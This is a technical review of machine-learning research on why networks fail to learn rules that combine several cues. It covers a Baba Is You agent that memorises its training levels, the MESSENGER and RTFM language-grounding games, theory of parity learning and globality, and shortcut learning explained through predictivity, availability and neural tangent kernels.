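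The same network also failed on the test levels when it learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning was not the cause. After 200 updates, the imitating agent completed 50% of the training levels and 4% of the test levels. These figures were 77% and 3% after 2,000 updates, and 98% and 9% after 10,000. Test success had been 10% after a single update, so further training did not improve performance in new cells.

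The agent may have scored below random moves partly because a random walk sometimes hits the goal, while an agent that keeps moving in the wrong direction can spend all 20 steps against a wall. But the way the researchers divided the cells may also have taught the agent a false rule. In training, they kept only the *goal* out of the 15 reserved cells. The controlled object could start in any cell except the goal's, as the count of 2,940 levels also suggests. So whenever Baba or the flag stood in a reserved cell during training, it was the object the agent controlled. This happened in 15 out of every 35 starting positions, or 43%, and in those levels the agent could infer the object's role from its position without using the words.

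In the test the pattern was reversed. The goal always stood in a reserved cell, and in 60% of starting positions the controlled object did not. An agent that had learned the training pattern would mistake the goal for the object it controlled and head the wrong way. Pennisi and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but keeping both objects out of the reserved cells during training would be an easy way to check it. The reversal could explain why the trained agents did worse than chance. It probably does not explain why the words caused difficulty, because agents that had a simpler cue overcame the misleading pattern.

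### Replacing the words

The researchers gave the agent its role in two simpler ways. In *role injection*, they appended the role to the features as a pair of numbers, one of them 1 and the other 0, so that the encoder did not have to extract it from the picture. In the *visual hint* condition, the role came from the green dot or the orange square. All the agents in this table learned by imitation for 200 updates:

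| Task and cue | Success in training | Success on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Role rebinding, words alone | 50% | 4% |
| Role rebinding, role injected into the features | 99% | 67% |
| Role rebinding, coloured marker | 96% | 78% |
| No rebinding | 99% | 80% |

The last row gives a baseline for the others. A network trained this way completed only 80% of the test levels even when its role never changed. The agent with the marker came within two percentage points of that, so swapping roles barely reduced performance when the network could get the role from a single object.

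Injecting the role did not improve the no-rebinding agent, which scored 79% with the extra input, so the benefit in the rebinding task came from the information rather than the larger feature layer. Pennisi and colleagues describe the part of the network after the injection as a linear head, but a purely linear head could not have used the role just by adding it in. A given role would then change the score for "right" by the same amount on every board, whereas it has to favour "right" on some boards and "left" on others. Either a nonlinear layer followed the injection, or earlier layers had already mixed some information about the role into the features.

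The marker did not help immediately. After 20 updates, the agent with the marker completed 29% of the training levels and 6% of the test levels. It still had to learn that the marker reversed the correct direction, as the formula above requires.

The difference between 4% and 78% shows that the words were the obstacle, but not which property of the words was responsible. The marker is a patch of colour in one place, and its two versions differ in both colour and shape. To tell BABA from FLAG, the network has to distinguish small white letters. The researchers did not match the two cues for size or visibility. Using the marker also halved the number of training levels, from about 2,940 to 1,470. That could have helped, because each role always looked the same, or hurt, because a smaller set is easier to memorize. The halving also suggests that the word blocks either disappeared in this condition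 or stayed in one fixed order.

A row of words in a fixed order would be a better control. It would keep the same blocks and letters and have as few states as the marker, but the first word alone would identify the role. If an agent generalized with this row, its earlier trouble must have come from having to combine the words. If it failed, the appearance of the words would be a likelier cause. The converse test would use two coloured markers whose combination indicates the role. Pennisi and colleagues report neither test, so the configural explanation is plausible, but other explanations have not been ruled out.

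### What the network had learned

To see what the agents relied on, the researchers used *attribution*, a family of methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. In their examples, the positions of Baba and the flag contributed most to the chosen move for both the no-rebinding and the rebinding agent, and the rules contributed little. The rebinding agent spread its probability more evenly over the possible moves, as one would expect if it represents where both objects are but not which of them it controls.

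Not every agent in the study can have ignored the words. When neither object stands in a reserved cell, the same board occurs in training with both role assignments, which require opposite moves. An agent that ignored the words would get about half of these boards right. It could also solve the 43% of levels in which a reserved cell reveals the roles, so it would complete roughly 71% of the training levels in total. The agents that reached 95% and 98% must have used the words on familiar boards, presumably by learning a separate response to each combination of words and positions. Ignoring the words is a better explanation for the regularized agent, which completed only 38% of its training levels.

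The linear probes support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence than they seem. Pennisi and colleagues report the probe results as F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Guessing between two answers scores about 50.

| Probe of the encoder for the binding rule | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Object substitution, random weights | 61 | 60 |
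| Object substitution, trained | 68 | 59 |
| Role rebinding, random weights | 64 | 43 |
| Role rebinding, trained | 48 | 49 |

The trained rebinding encoder scored no better than chance on the test, so the probe found no sign that training had made the role easier to extract. The object-substitution encoder scored 59 on the test, no better than the 60 achieved by the encoder with random weights, whose score varied by about 9 points. The researchers thought the object-substitution encoder was somewhat sensitive to the rules and cited a test score of 68, but their table lists 68 as the training score.

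Yet the object-substitution agent completed 94% of its test levels, so a probe can find nothing even in an agent that plays well. That agent did not need to distinguish the two rules, because it could treat both Baba and the rock as the thing it controlled. An agent does need the distinction in role rebinding, which makes the probe more relevant there, but the network could still have encoded it in a form that a weighted sum misses. The paper does not report probes of the agents that generalized with the marker or with the extra objects described below. Such probes would show whether the role becomes readable when the agent succeeds.

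Another probe predicted which of eight directions led from the controlled object to the goal. Without role rebinding, its test score was 24 with random weights and 35 after training. With role rebinding, it was 35 with random weights and 31 after training. Pennisi and colleagues suggest that the network encoded the objects' positions but guessed between opposite directions, which they expected to give a score near 25. But with perfect position information, such guessing would be right about half of the time, so a score of 31 neither confirms nor rules out their explanation.

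### More varied levels

With fewer than 3,000 training levels, memorizing may simply have been easier for the network than learning to use the words. To make memorization harder, the researchers added two harmless objects to each level, a patch of lava and a skull, with which the agent could not interact. Two different objects fit into the 34 free cells in 1,122 ways, so about 3.3 million levels became possible. The agent trained on 10,000 of them. These are its results next to those of the agent that saw the original levels, again with training by imitation:

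| Updates | Original levels: training | Original levels: test | Extra objects: training | Extra objects: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 4% | 49% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 77% | 3% | 99% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 9% | 100% | 67% |

The last row is the best evidence that this network can learn to use the words in new positions. However, Pennisi and colleagues caution in a footnote that the 67% is from one successful run and that training was unstable. The result therefore shows that extra objects can work, but not how often they do.

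Their explanation is that the extra objects prevent naive memorization and so push the network towards the true rule. But if the objects had only made memorization harder, the agent should have fitted its training levels more slowly. Instead, it reached 99% after 2,000 updates, compared with 77% for the agent on the original levels. The faster learning may mean that the agent had found the rule by then, since an agent that finds the rule can fit all its levels at once, while one that memorizes has to store them piece by piece. The training set was also more than three times as large, which would matter if each update covered more examples. And the extra objects sometimes stood in the reserved cells, which may have made the agent less likely to learn, wrongly, that it controls anything there. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

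Random noise in the pixels did not help. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each input value and trained the agent on 10,000 examples for 2,000 updates. It then completed 6% of the test levels, compared with 54% for the agent that saw extra objects for equally long. The researchers concluded that training data must vary "at the relevant level of abstraction", meaning in its objects and not just its pixels. That may be true, but the agent with noisy pixels had completed only 36% of its *training* levels, so it had not yet learned the task. Its low test score is therefore weak evidence about whether noise helps or hinders generalization. Weaker noise or longer training would make a fairer comparison.

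On the original levels, the words were harder in that the agent learned them in training but failed to generalize. They were also slower to learn. After 200 updates, the agent with the marker completed 78% of its test levels, while the agent with words and extra objects completed 4%, and only 54% after 2,000 updates. The successful run shows that the network could represent the rule. It is less clear whether an easier cue displaced the words, because the only obvious candidate is the position of the reserved cells, which nobody varied separately.

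The experiment does not show how much the agent differs from people, because it included no human participants. Pennisi and colleagues nonetheless call the task easy and intuitive for humans, and conclude that people look for an abstract pattern where the agent memorizes. People who can read have a large advantage because they already understand BABA IS YOU as a sentence, whereas the network began with random weights and had to learn that the letters meant anything. A comparison with people who had to learn four unfamiliar strings of symbols would be more informative. The experiments on biconditional discriminations suggest that these people would need some practice too.

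### Roles in other games

Another project on the same puzzle game began before this experiment was published. In *Baba is AI*, a master's-level benchmark project at MIT, Jens (2023) tested supervised and reinforcement learning models on a small set of rule-block tasks to find when they fail to generalize. The benchmark is designed for agents that must learn to change the rules as well as follow the ones displayed. The later paper *Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) tested only language models.

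*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduced a closer parallel, MESSENGER. The agent must carry a message to a goal on a ten-by-ten grid while avoiding an enemy. Twelve kinds of character, such as a mage, a dog and a plane, can fill these roles, and a written manual describes who has which role in the current game. In the simplest stage, three characters stand still two steps from the agent, which must touch the right one. In the test games, a character is the message or the goal only if it never had that role in training.

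Hanjie and colleagues gave two of their agents the correct roles in different forms. One received a list naming the character in each role, and the network appended this list to its features, much as in role injection. This agent won 89% of the training games in the simplest stage and 18% of the test games. For the other agent, the researchers put each character's description into that character's own cell on the grid. That agent won 97% of both the training and the test games.

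Both agents could tell who had which role, but they had to use the information differently. The first agent had to match a name in a list to a symbol on the grid. For the second agent, "enemy" was a property of the thing in the cell, much like a colour. The large difference in their test scores supports the idea that the form of a cue matters, in a game that has no blocks to decipher and tests new role assignments instead of new positions. The comparison is imperfect because the description replaced the character's identity in the cell, so the second agent could not memorize, for example, that the dog was usually the goal.

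The list also shows why role injection worked better for Pennisi and colleagues. Their agent had to use only two role assignments, both of which it had seen many times in training, whereas the agent in MESSENGER had to apply a list it had never seen.

An agent can learn by itself to put the roles in the right cells. Hanjie and colleagues built a network that uses attention to match each character to the sentence about it in the manual, then fills the character's cell with the contents of that sentence. It won 85% of the test games in the simplest stage. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, added a similar mechanism to a *world model*, a network that predicts how a game will unfold so that the policy can train on the predictions. Their agent won every test game in that stage. Dynalang, an earlier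 world-model agent, won almost none, and Nguyen and Lee suspect this was because it had no explicit way to link sentences to characters.

Attention did not remove every shortcut. In the second stage the characters can move, and every training game had one that chased the agent, one that fled and one that stood still. The new agent won 97% of development games with this mixture of movements but only 52% of test games with other mixtures. An older method with a correction for accidental links between characters and roles won 76%. Nguyen and Lee think their agent may have lacked such a correction, although the change in movements could also have hurt it directly.

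Pennisi and colleagues' remedy of more varied levels was not enough in a game called Read to Fight Monsters. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) gave an agent a goal, such as defeating a certain team, and a document that explained which monsters belonged to which team and which weapons worked against them. The agent had to combine the goal, the document and the scene to pick up the right weapon and attack the right monster. The researchers generated more than two million assignments of monsters, teams and weapons, with no overlap between training and testing. Even in the simplest version, on a six-by-six grid, a plain convolutional network showed no generalization gap but barely learned to play, winning only 24% of its training games and 25% of its test games.

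A network that let the text and the scene modify each other at every layer won 84% of games in training and 83% in testing. These are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points. When Zhong and colleagues removed any one of three links between the goal, the document and the scene, the win rate stayed near 50%. The weakened agents often picked up a random weapon and then attacked the right monster, so they had learned only part of the rule. In a simpler game with a fixed goal and rules like those of rock-paper-scissors, all the networks generalized to new rules.

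Hanjie and colleagues later added a memory to the network that had won 84% and tested it on MESSENGER, which has 44 training games instead of millions. In MESSENGER's simplest stage, the network won 98% of the training games and 2.5% of the test games. MESSENGER differs from the earlier game in many ways besides the number of training examples, but the pattern fits the idea that variety discourages memorization. When there are too many games to memorize, an agent that cannot find the joint rule also does badly in training, as the plain network did when it won 24%.

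## Why a joint rule gives the learner little to start from

One explanation for the gap is that the first training updates carry little information about a configural rule. Gradient descent strengthens whatever already correlates with the answer, and no single element of a configural cue does. The network may learn something else in the meantime.

### The first update

We can code the four pairs that defined a configural cue with A and X as +1, B and Y as −1, and the answer as +1 or −1. The rule is then y = x₁x₂, which is an exclusive-or. In a comparison task, a coloured marker x₃ gives the answer by itself, so y = x₃.

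A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights start at zero and the loss is half the squared error, the first update to each weight is proportional to the average of that input times the answer, y. This average is the input's covariance with y, because the inputs average zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | y = x₁x₂ | y × x₁ | y × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
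| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product y × x₃ is 1 on every trial, so the marker x₃ has a covariance of 1 with the answer y. With a step size of 0.1, the marker's weight rises to 0.1 after one update and 0.19 after two. The weights on x₁ and x₂ stay at zero.

A hidden layer can contain a unit that correlates with the answer even though neither input does. Suppose one unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂). Its output is 2 when both inputs are +1 and 0 in the other three rows. The average of y times this output is 0.5, so the next layer can begin to use the unit on the first update.

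The unit's incoming weights also get a signal, but only from examples that activate the unit. Here that is the first row, where y × x₁ and y × x₂ are both +1. Averaged over all four rows, the signal for each incoming weight is 0.25 times the unit's weight in the next layer. If that next-layer weight is positive, both incoming weights grow and the unit responds more strongly to the pair.

In an image, the pair sits among many irrelevant inputs, which weaken the signal. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, derived the gradient for a hidden unit that starts with a weight of 1 on every input and is therefore active when most inputs are +1. For 49 inputs, their formula gives these signals, ignoring the sign:

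| Elements in the cue | Signal for each relevant input | Signal for each irrelevant input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.00008 |

(A three-element cue gets no signal from this symmetrical starting point, though it does from others.) A network estimates these averages from a limited number of examples, and an average over N examples fluctuates by roughly 0.7/√N. The pair's signal is nearly nine times weaker than the single cue's, but it is easy to detect because it equals this noise at about 150 examples. A four-element cue's signal needs about 340,000.

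### Searching among combinations

The number of candidate rules also grows quickly with the number of inputs each rule combines. Fifty inputs give 50 possible single cues, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Theorists study this problem with *parities*, which extend the exclusive-or to k inputs. The answer is the product of the k relevant inputs, so it depends on whether an even or odd number of them are −1.

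A nearly correct guess at a parity rule predicts no better than a completely wrong one. If the true rule uses inputs 3, 8 and 20, a guess of 3, 8 and 21 has zero correlation with the answer. Yet each labelled example eliminates about half of the wrong triples, so 20 examples will usually leave only the right one, and standard algebra can find it if the labels contain no errors. The search is hard for methods that learn only from noisy averages over examples, as gradient descent does. In 1998, Michael Kearns proved that such methods need exponentially many queries to learn some parities. For k relevant inputs out of n, the number is on the order of n^k.

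In practice, ordinary networks do learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many network designs on 10 to 30 inputs, of which two to four were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, every main design reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly.

Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant inputs grew steadily while accuracy stayed flat, so a flat learning curve doesn't show that a network has learned nothing about a joint rule. The network also doesn't seem to be searching blindly during the flat period. A blind search sometimes succeeds early by luck, but they saw no early success in a million runs.

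### What the proofs cover

Kearns's worst-case result shows only that every method of this kind fails on some parity, so a particular one, such as the parity of all the inputs, might still be easy to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that any fixed parity is hard if it is large enough, at least for a standard network with one hidden layer. Such a network can represent a parity of k inputs exactly with k + 1 hidden units. But when it starts from random weights and is trained by gradient descent with a little added noise, the number of steps it needs to do noticeably better than a trivial guess grows exponentially with k. For almost all settings of the weights, the gradient is so small that training resembles a random walk.

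The theorem requires k, the number of relevant inputs, to be at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the size of the network and the length of training. In ordinary settings k must therefore be in the hundreds, so the theorem does not apply to a pair of inputs. It also assumes a simplified loss function.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives another proof, for a tree-shaped model that can represent the parity of all n inputs. No bad local minima of the relevant kind block the way to the solution. But from one partly trained state, every downhill path has an order of at least n/2, so each path begins almost perfectly flat when n is large.

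The results for pairs are much more favourable. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a standard network with one hidden layer learns the exclusive-or of two of its d inputs by ordinary training on small random batches. The number of examples it needs is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best any method can do without knowing in advance which directions in the data matter.

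The proof also explains the slow start. The network begins near a *saddle point*, where the loss is nearly flat. The useful part of many hidden units then grows exponentially, but it starts so small that growth is slow at first. For example, a weight that starts at 0.01 and grows by 5% per step takes about 47 steps to reach 0.1 and another 47 to reach 1. The linear unit's weight on the marker avoids this delay because its first update is its largest.

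According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that, for any fixed k, fully connected networks of limited size need at least on the order of d^max(k−1, 1) steps to learn a parity of k out of d inputs when each step uses fresh examples. They have proved this only under particular assumptions, such as noisy gradient descent on the exact average loss. With 50 inputs, and ignoring constants, the formula gives 50 steps for a single input or a pair, 2,500 for a triple and 125,000 for four inputs.

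### When one element opens the way to the rest

A joint rule is much easier to learn if part of it is informative on its own. For example, if the target is y = x₁ + x₁x₂, the covariance of x₁ with the target is 1, so the network learns x₁ quickly. Some hidden units will then respond mainly when x₁ is +1. On those examples the remaining term, x₁x₂, equals x₂, so x₂ is now informative on its own too. With 50 inputs, the network then has to find one partner for x₁ among 49 inputs instead of one pair among 1,225.

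Theorists call this pattern a *staircase*. *Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) extends the example to x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to a product of k inputs. A network can learn the whole sum in time roughly proportional to the number of inputs n, while learning the last product alone takes time on the order of n^k.

The *leap* of a rule is the largest number of new elements that the network has to combine at once. It is 1 for the staircase and 2 for an exclusive-or. According to Glasgow, Emmanuel Abbe and others conjectured in a series of papers that a rule of leap L takes about d^max(L−1, 1) examples to learn. For leaps above 1, the supporting proof uses a modified training method that trains one layer at a time and is given the coordinates that describe the data.

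Uneven training data can accidentally give the network something to start from. If X appears four times as often as Y, the covariance of x₁ with the answer is 0.6 instead of zero. The network can start learning the exclusive-or from this relationship, though it may end up using x₁ alone.

Leaps also roughly rank the tasks in the grid game. The rule for the correct move has one factor when the roles are fixed, two when a marker gives the role and three when the words give it, so the conjectured exponents are 1, 1 and 2. This fits the test scores, which were far lower only when the words gave the role. The match is only suggestive, because the conjecture concerns fully connected networks that see independent inputs and fresh examples.

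### The globality degree

Few real inputs consist of independent values of +1 and −1. Abbe and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that applies to any collection of tokens, the *globality degree*. It is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ n^(−c)

for some constant c. Here n is the number of tokens, X[S] is the tokens at the chosen positions, Y is the answer, and I is the information that the first two items together carry about the answer. P̂ is the histogram, which records how often each token occurs anywhere in the input. The threshold lets the information shrink as the input gets longer, as long as it doesn't shrink exponentially.

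A parity of k inputs out of n has a globality of k if k is at most n/2. In the loop task, the learner must tell one loop of 2n points from two loops of n. Abbe and colleagues prove that this task has a globality of at least n, because fewer than n links give no information about which case holds.

The lemma describes the task but does not prove that a network will fail to learn it. The evidence for failure is partly experimental. The model with 10 million weights failed from n = 7, and models with 25 and 85 million weights also needed steeply more training as n grew. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They proved only that high globality prevents learning, and only for a variant with either one loop of 3n points or three loops of n. The proof also assumes training on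 the exact average loss with noise or limited numerical precision.

The same experiments show that one way around the barrier is to mix loops of all sizes from 2 to 7 into the training data. With this mix, the model began to beat chance at size 7 within the first 30,000 steps because it could build up from the smaller loops.

The other way is a *scratchpad*, a sequence of intermediate steps that the model learns to write before it answers. For a parity, the steps can be the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃, …. Each depends on only two earlier tokens, so the globality falls to 2. With these steps, a transformer learned the parity of the first 200 of 400 inputs. For the loops, the steps list the points along the path, which reduces the globality to 3. Someone who knows the solution has to supply the steps. Abbe and colleagues' second conjecture, which they proved for the same variant of the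 task, is that giving the model room to write does not help by itself.

### A disagreement about parity

The parity of *all* the inputs is another test of the theory. The histogram shows how many inputs are −1, which determines the parity, so the globality is low. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some standard transformer can learn this parity.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They proved that an idealized transformer, in which each attention head looks at exactly one position, has to write a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the input to compute parity. In their experiments on inputs of up to 500 bits, real transformers succeeded when the scratchpad included at least about every third running parity.

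Both accounts predict trouble on the loop task, but they rely on different properties of the task. Amiri and colleagues attribute the difficulty of full parity to its high *sensitivity*, meaning that flipping any one input flips the answer. Earlier work they review found that transformers can represent such functions only with very finely tuned weights, and in practice they don't find these weights for long inputs. The proof about intermediate steps concerns what the idealized model can represent, so it doesn't show what an ordinary transformer can learn.

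Neither theory gives a reason to expect that a network would fail to learn a two-element cue. A pair has a globality of 2 however many inputs there are, and only two of those inputs can flip the answer.

### Loops, strings and mazes in images

Lotfi and colleagues adapted these ideas to vision, counting image patches instead of tokens. One of their tasks shows the loops as points and lines, and another replaces the lines with tangled strings. In two more tasks, the learner must decide whether a path connects two marked cells in a rectangular or circular maze. In the last, a handwritten digit in the corner of a grid indicates a row of small pictures, and the answer depends on whether the number of cars in that row is odd or even.

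When random patches were hidden during both training and testing, a pretrained vision model still classified photographs well with 90% of each image hidden. But it could not learn the loop task with 12 points once 30% of each image was hidden.

Without intermediate steps, Vision Transformers with 22 million to 632 million weights all stayed at chance on the full-sized tasks, even with a million training images. Pretraining helped on smaller loops, but the advantage disappeared as the number of points grew. Without running code, the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini scored between 62% and 69% on loops of six points and about 50% on loops of ten. All three are far behind current models.

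The researchers then trained the networks to draw the solution as well as answer the question. In the loop task, the drawing colours in the loop that passes through the rightmost point. With this extra supervision, large enough networks learned every task except the strings task. They learned to colour the loop in stages, starting with the rightmost point, then adding its two neighbours, then roughly two more points at each later stage.

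A further version drew the solution step by step, looking only at its latest drawing each time. It learned all of the tasks, including the strings, with smaller networks. It also coped better with problems that were harder than its training examples:

| Training and test | One drawing | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, then mazes with longer paths | 54% | 99.8% |
| Rows of 2 to 4 pictures, then rows of 5 | 49% | 82% |
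| Loops with 12 points, then larger loops | 65% | 88% |

The row of pictures most resembles a small configural cue. Its grid has seven rows and seven columns, and the pointer selects a row with four pictures. Lotfi and colleagues put the globality at five, counting the pointer and the four pictures. Strictly, the four pictures alone carry a little information, because the pointer selects their row about one time in six. Either way, the globality is small and constant, but every network without a drawing still failed.

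Even when globality is constant, a network may not learn a rule in a realistic amount of training. Lotfi and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow roughly as n^k, where n is the number of patches and k is the globality. If each of the 49 cells counts as one patch, this gives about 2,400 for a pair and 5.8 million for a group of four. A network can therefore fail on the row of pictures but still learn an exclusive-or of two objects fairly easily.

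### A weak signal and too few examples

In the grid game, the word-block agent learned its training levels but not the rule. A weak early signal cannot fully explain this if a pair is only slow to learn. Most of the theory assumes a stream of fresh examples, which leaves the learner nothing to memorize. But the agent saw the same levels repeatedly, so it could reduce its loss by memorizing them without first finding the pair.

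Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, measured how the number of examples affects this race between the rule and memorization. He trained a transformer for up to 10,000 steps on parities in which half of the inputs were relevant. These are the results for 18 inputs:

| Training examples | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% |
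| 80,000 | 51% | 50% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorized them and did little better than chance on new ones, much like the word-block agent. With 80,000, it could neither memorize the examples nor find the rule in the time available. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the number of examples, it learned the rule perfectly from 80,000 examples. More varied data could still slow learning. On parities of 22 inputs, the transformer reached 90% training accuracy with 24,000 examples, but only 77% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps.

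A simpler, fully connected network did not slow down in this way. With 8,000 examples it reliably learned parities of up to 16 inputs, and with 80,000 it reached 22. The two networks are only loosely comparable, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and was trained with different settings.

These results fit with the finding that adding extra objects to the grid game helps. They also suggest that this remedy has a limit, since variety that prevents memorization can also make the rule slower to learn. But a parity with nine relevant inputs is a far harder rule than a row of word blocks, so the best number of examples will not carry over between them.

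Longer training might have helped the word-block agent too. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on a small, fixed set of examples with weight decay, some memorized the set first and began to generalize only much later, a delay called *grokking*. The agent's high training score and low test score could mean that it was still early in this process or that it would never have found the rule.

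The methods that worked for loops and mazes suggest a more direct test. Pennisi and colleagues could keep the original levels and train the network to name the object it controls as well as choose a move. This would split the three-way product into two smaller steps, as a drawing does for a maze. If the agent then succeeded in new cells, the weak signal from the words probably caused its earlier failure. If it named the object correctly in new cells but still moved the wrong way, the problem would be how the network combines the role with the positions.

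## Why the easier cue wins when several predict the answer

A network may fail to learn a configural cue that it could have learned if it were the only cue available, because an easier cue reduces the training error first. Gradient descent responds only to the error that remains. Once the easier cue gives the right answer on most examples, the remaining examples may be too few for the network to learn the configural cue.

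LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that an easier cue can win over an exclusive-or. Every input is +1 or −1. The product of the first two inputs determines the answer, while the third input alone agrees with the answer on all but a share λ of the examples.

Early in training, the network's responses to the pair and to the single cue both grow exponentially, but the single cue has a large head start. As the network becomes more confident, each example contributes to the update in proportion to

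1 / (1 + e^γ),

where γ is the *margin*, which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.047 at a margin of 3. The examples on which the single cue works soon contribute almost nothing, and they are nearly all the examples.

If the exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the single cue works and 0% where it fails. This is still true after about as many training steps as Glasgow's proof requires for learning the exclusive-or with no other cue present.

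The response to the pair can recover when λ, the fraction of examples on which the single cue fails, is larger. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several hidden units began to respond to the pair at around step 500, while others kept responding to the single cue. In an idealized version with one hidden unit, the response to the pair grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 when λ is 10%, 0.09 when it is 1%, and 0.014 when it is 0.1%.

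### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use two properties to explain which feature a network relies on when several predict the answer. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They call a feature a *shortcut* if it is more available but less predictive than the *core* feature.

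To vary the two properties separately, they generated artificial data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden values, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each value comes from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of yμ. The best guess from one value alone is its sign, so its predictivity is

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)).

A larger μ makes a feature more predictive. For example, μ = 0.52 gives a predictivity of 0.7, and μ = 1.28 gives 0.9.

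The network receives neither value directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's *amplification*. Raising it is like making an object larger or repeating it. A second factor, *nesting*, is the number of random nonlinear layers that a feature passes through before it enters the input. With no nesting, a weighted sum can recover the feature. With more nesting, the network has to undo more layers.

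Even an ideal classifier may make some use of the shortcut, since both features carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far a network departs from the ideal. They tested it on a grid of n = 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and calculated

reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ),

where ŷ is the network's decision, coded as 1 or 0. The result is +1 if only the shortcut matters and −1 if only the core feature does. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier.

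The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 throughout. Networks favoured the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more amplified, and with enough amplification they favoured it even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. When both features were equally amplified, networks favoured the less nested one.

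Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours depended on the two hidden values. The network relied more on the object that covered more pixels. When the shortcut object was four times as large as the other, the network relied more on it even if it was less predictive.

They also used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The bird indicated the right answer in 99% of training images, yet the networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning it grey made the networks rely more on the bird.

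### The kernel argument

A network could compensate for an amplified feature by giving it a smaller weight. One explanation for why it doesn't is based on the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so researchers can calculate in advance how learning will proceed.

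The calculation splits the answers into separate patterns, called *eigenfunctions*, each with an *eigenvalue* κ that determines how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the error on a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−cκt), where t is training time and c is the step size. A pattern with a large eigenvalue reflects a similarity that many examples share, so a training step on one also improves the output on the others.

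Hermann and colleagues used this method to calculate how sensitive a network is to the amplification of each feature. A linear network is equally sensitive to both, however strongly each is amplified. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. By this rule, it is more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.7 than to a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once the shortcut's amplification is more than 2.4 times the core feature's. The proof approximates the kernel and assumes that the examples of each class lie close together. In the proof, the features also don't differ until the ninth derivative, so it predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

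In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) dropped the assumption that examples lie close together. They studied linear networks on data in which most examples belong to large groups that share the shortcut, while the exceptions belong to small groups. The larger groups have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

They also have more influence after training has finished. Suppose that the centres of the groups lie in perpendicular directions, each at a distance of 1 from the origin. The final weight on a group's direction then has the size

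π / (σ² + π),

where π is the group's share of the examples and σ² is the variance within groups. With a variance of 1, a group with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and a group with 5% gets 0.05. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. Linear networks can therefore favour a shortcut too, if most examples share it and the groups are spread out.

Controlling the margin is not enough to remove the bias. A rival explanation is that the bias comes from loss functions that keep rewarding larger margins after the network has every training example right. But Lim and colleagues proved that, in linear networks, a strong penalty on the size of the output leads to the same decision boundary as a squared-error loss, which still favours the larger groups.

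### Where an arrangement stands

An arrangement should have low availability because it is nested, meaning the network has to compute it from its parts, and because the details that distinguish one arrangement from another are often small on the screen. This is an inference, since Hermann and colleagues did not test cues that combine several objects. Size may matter less than nesting in the grid game, where a row of word blocks covers more of the screen than a dot does.

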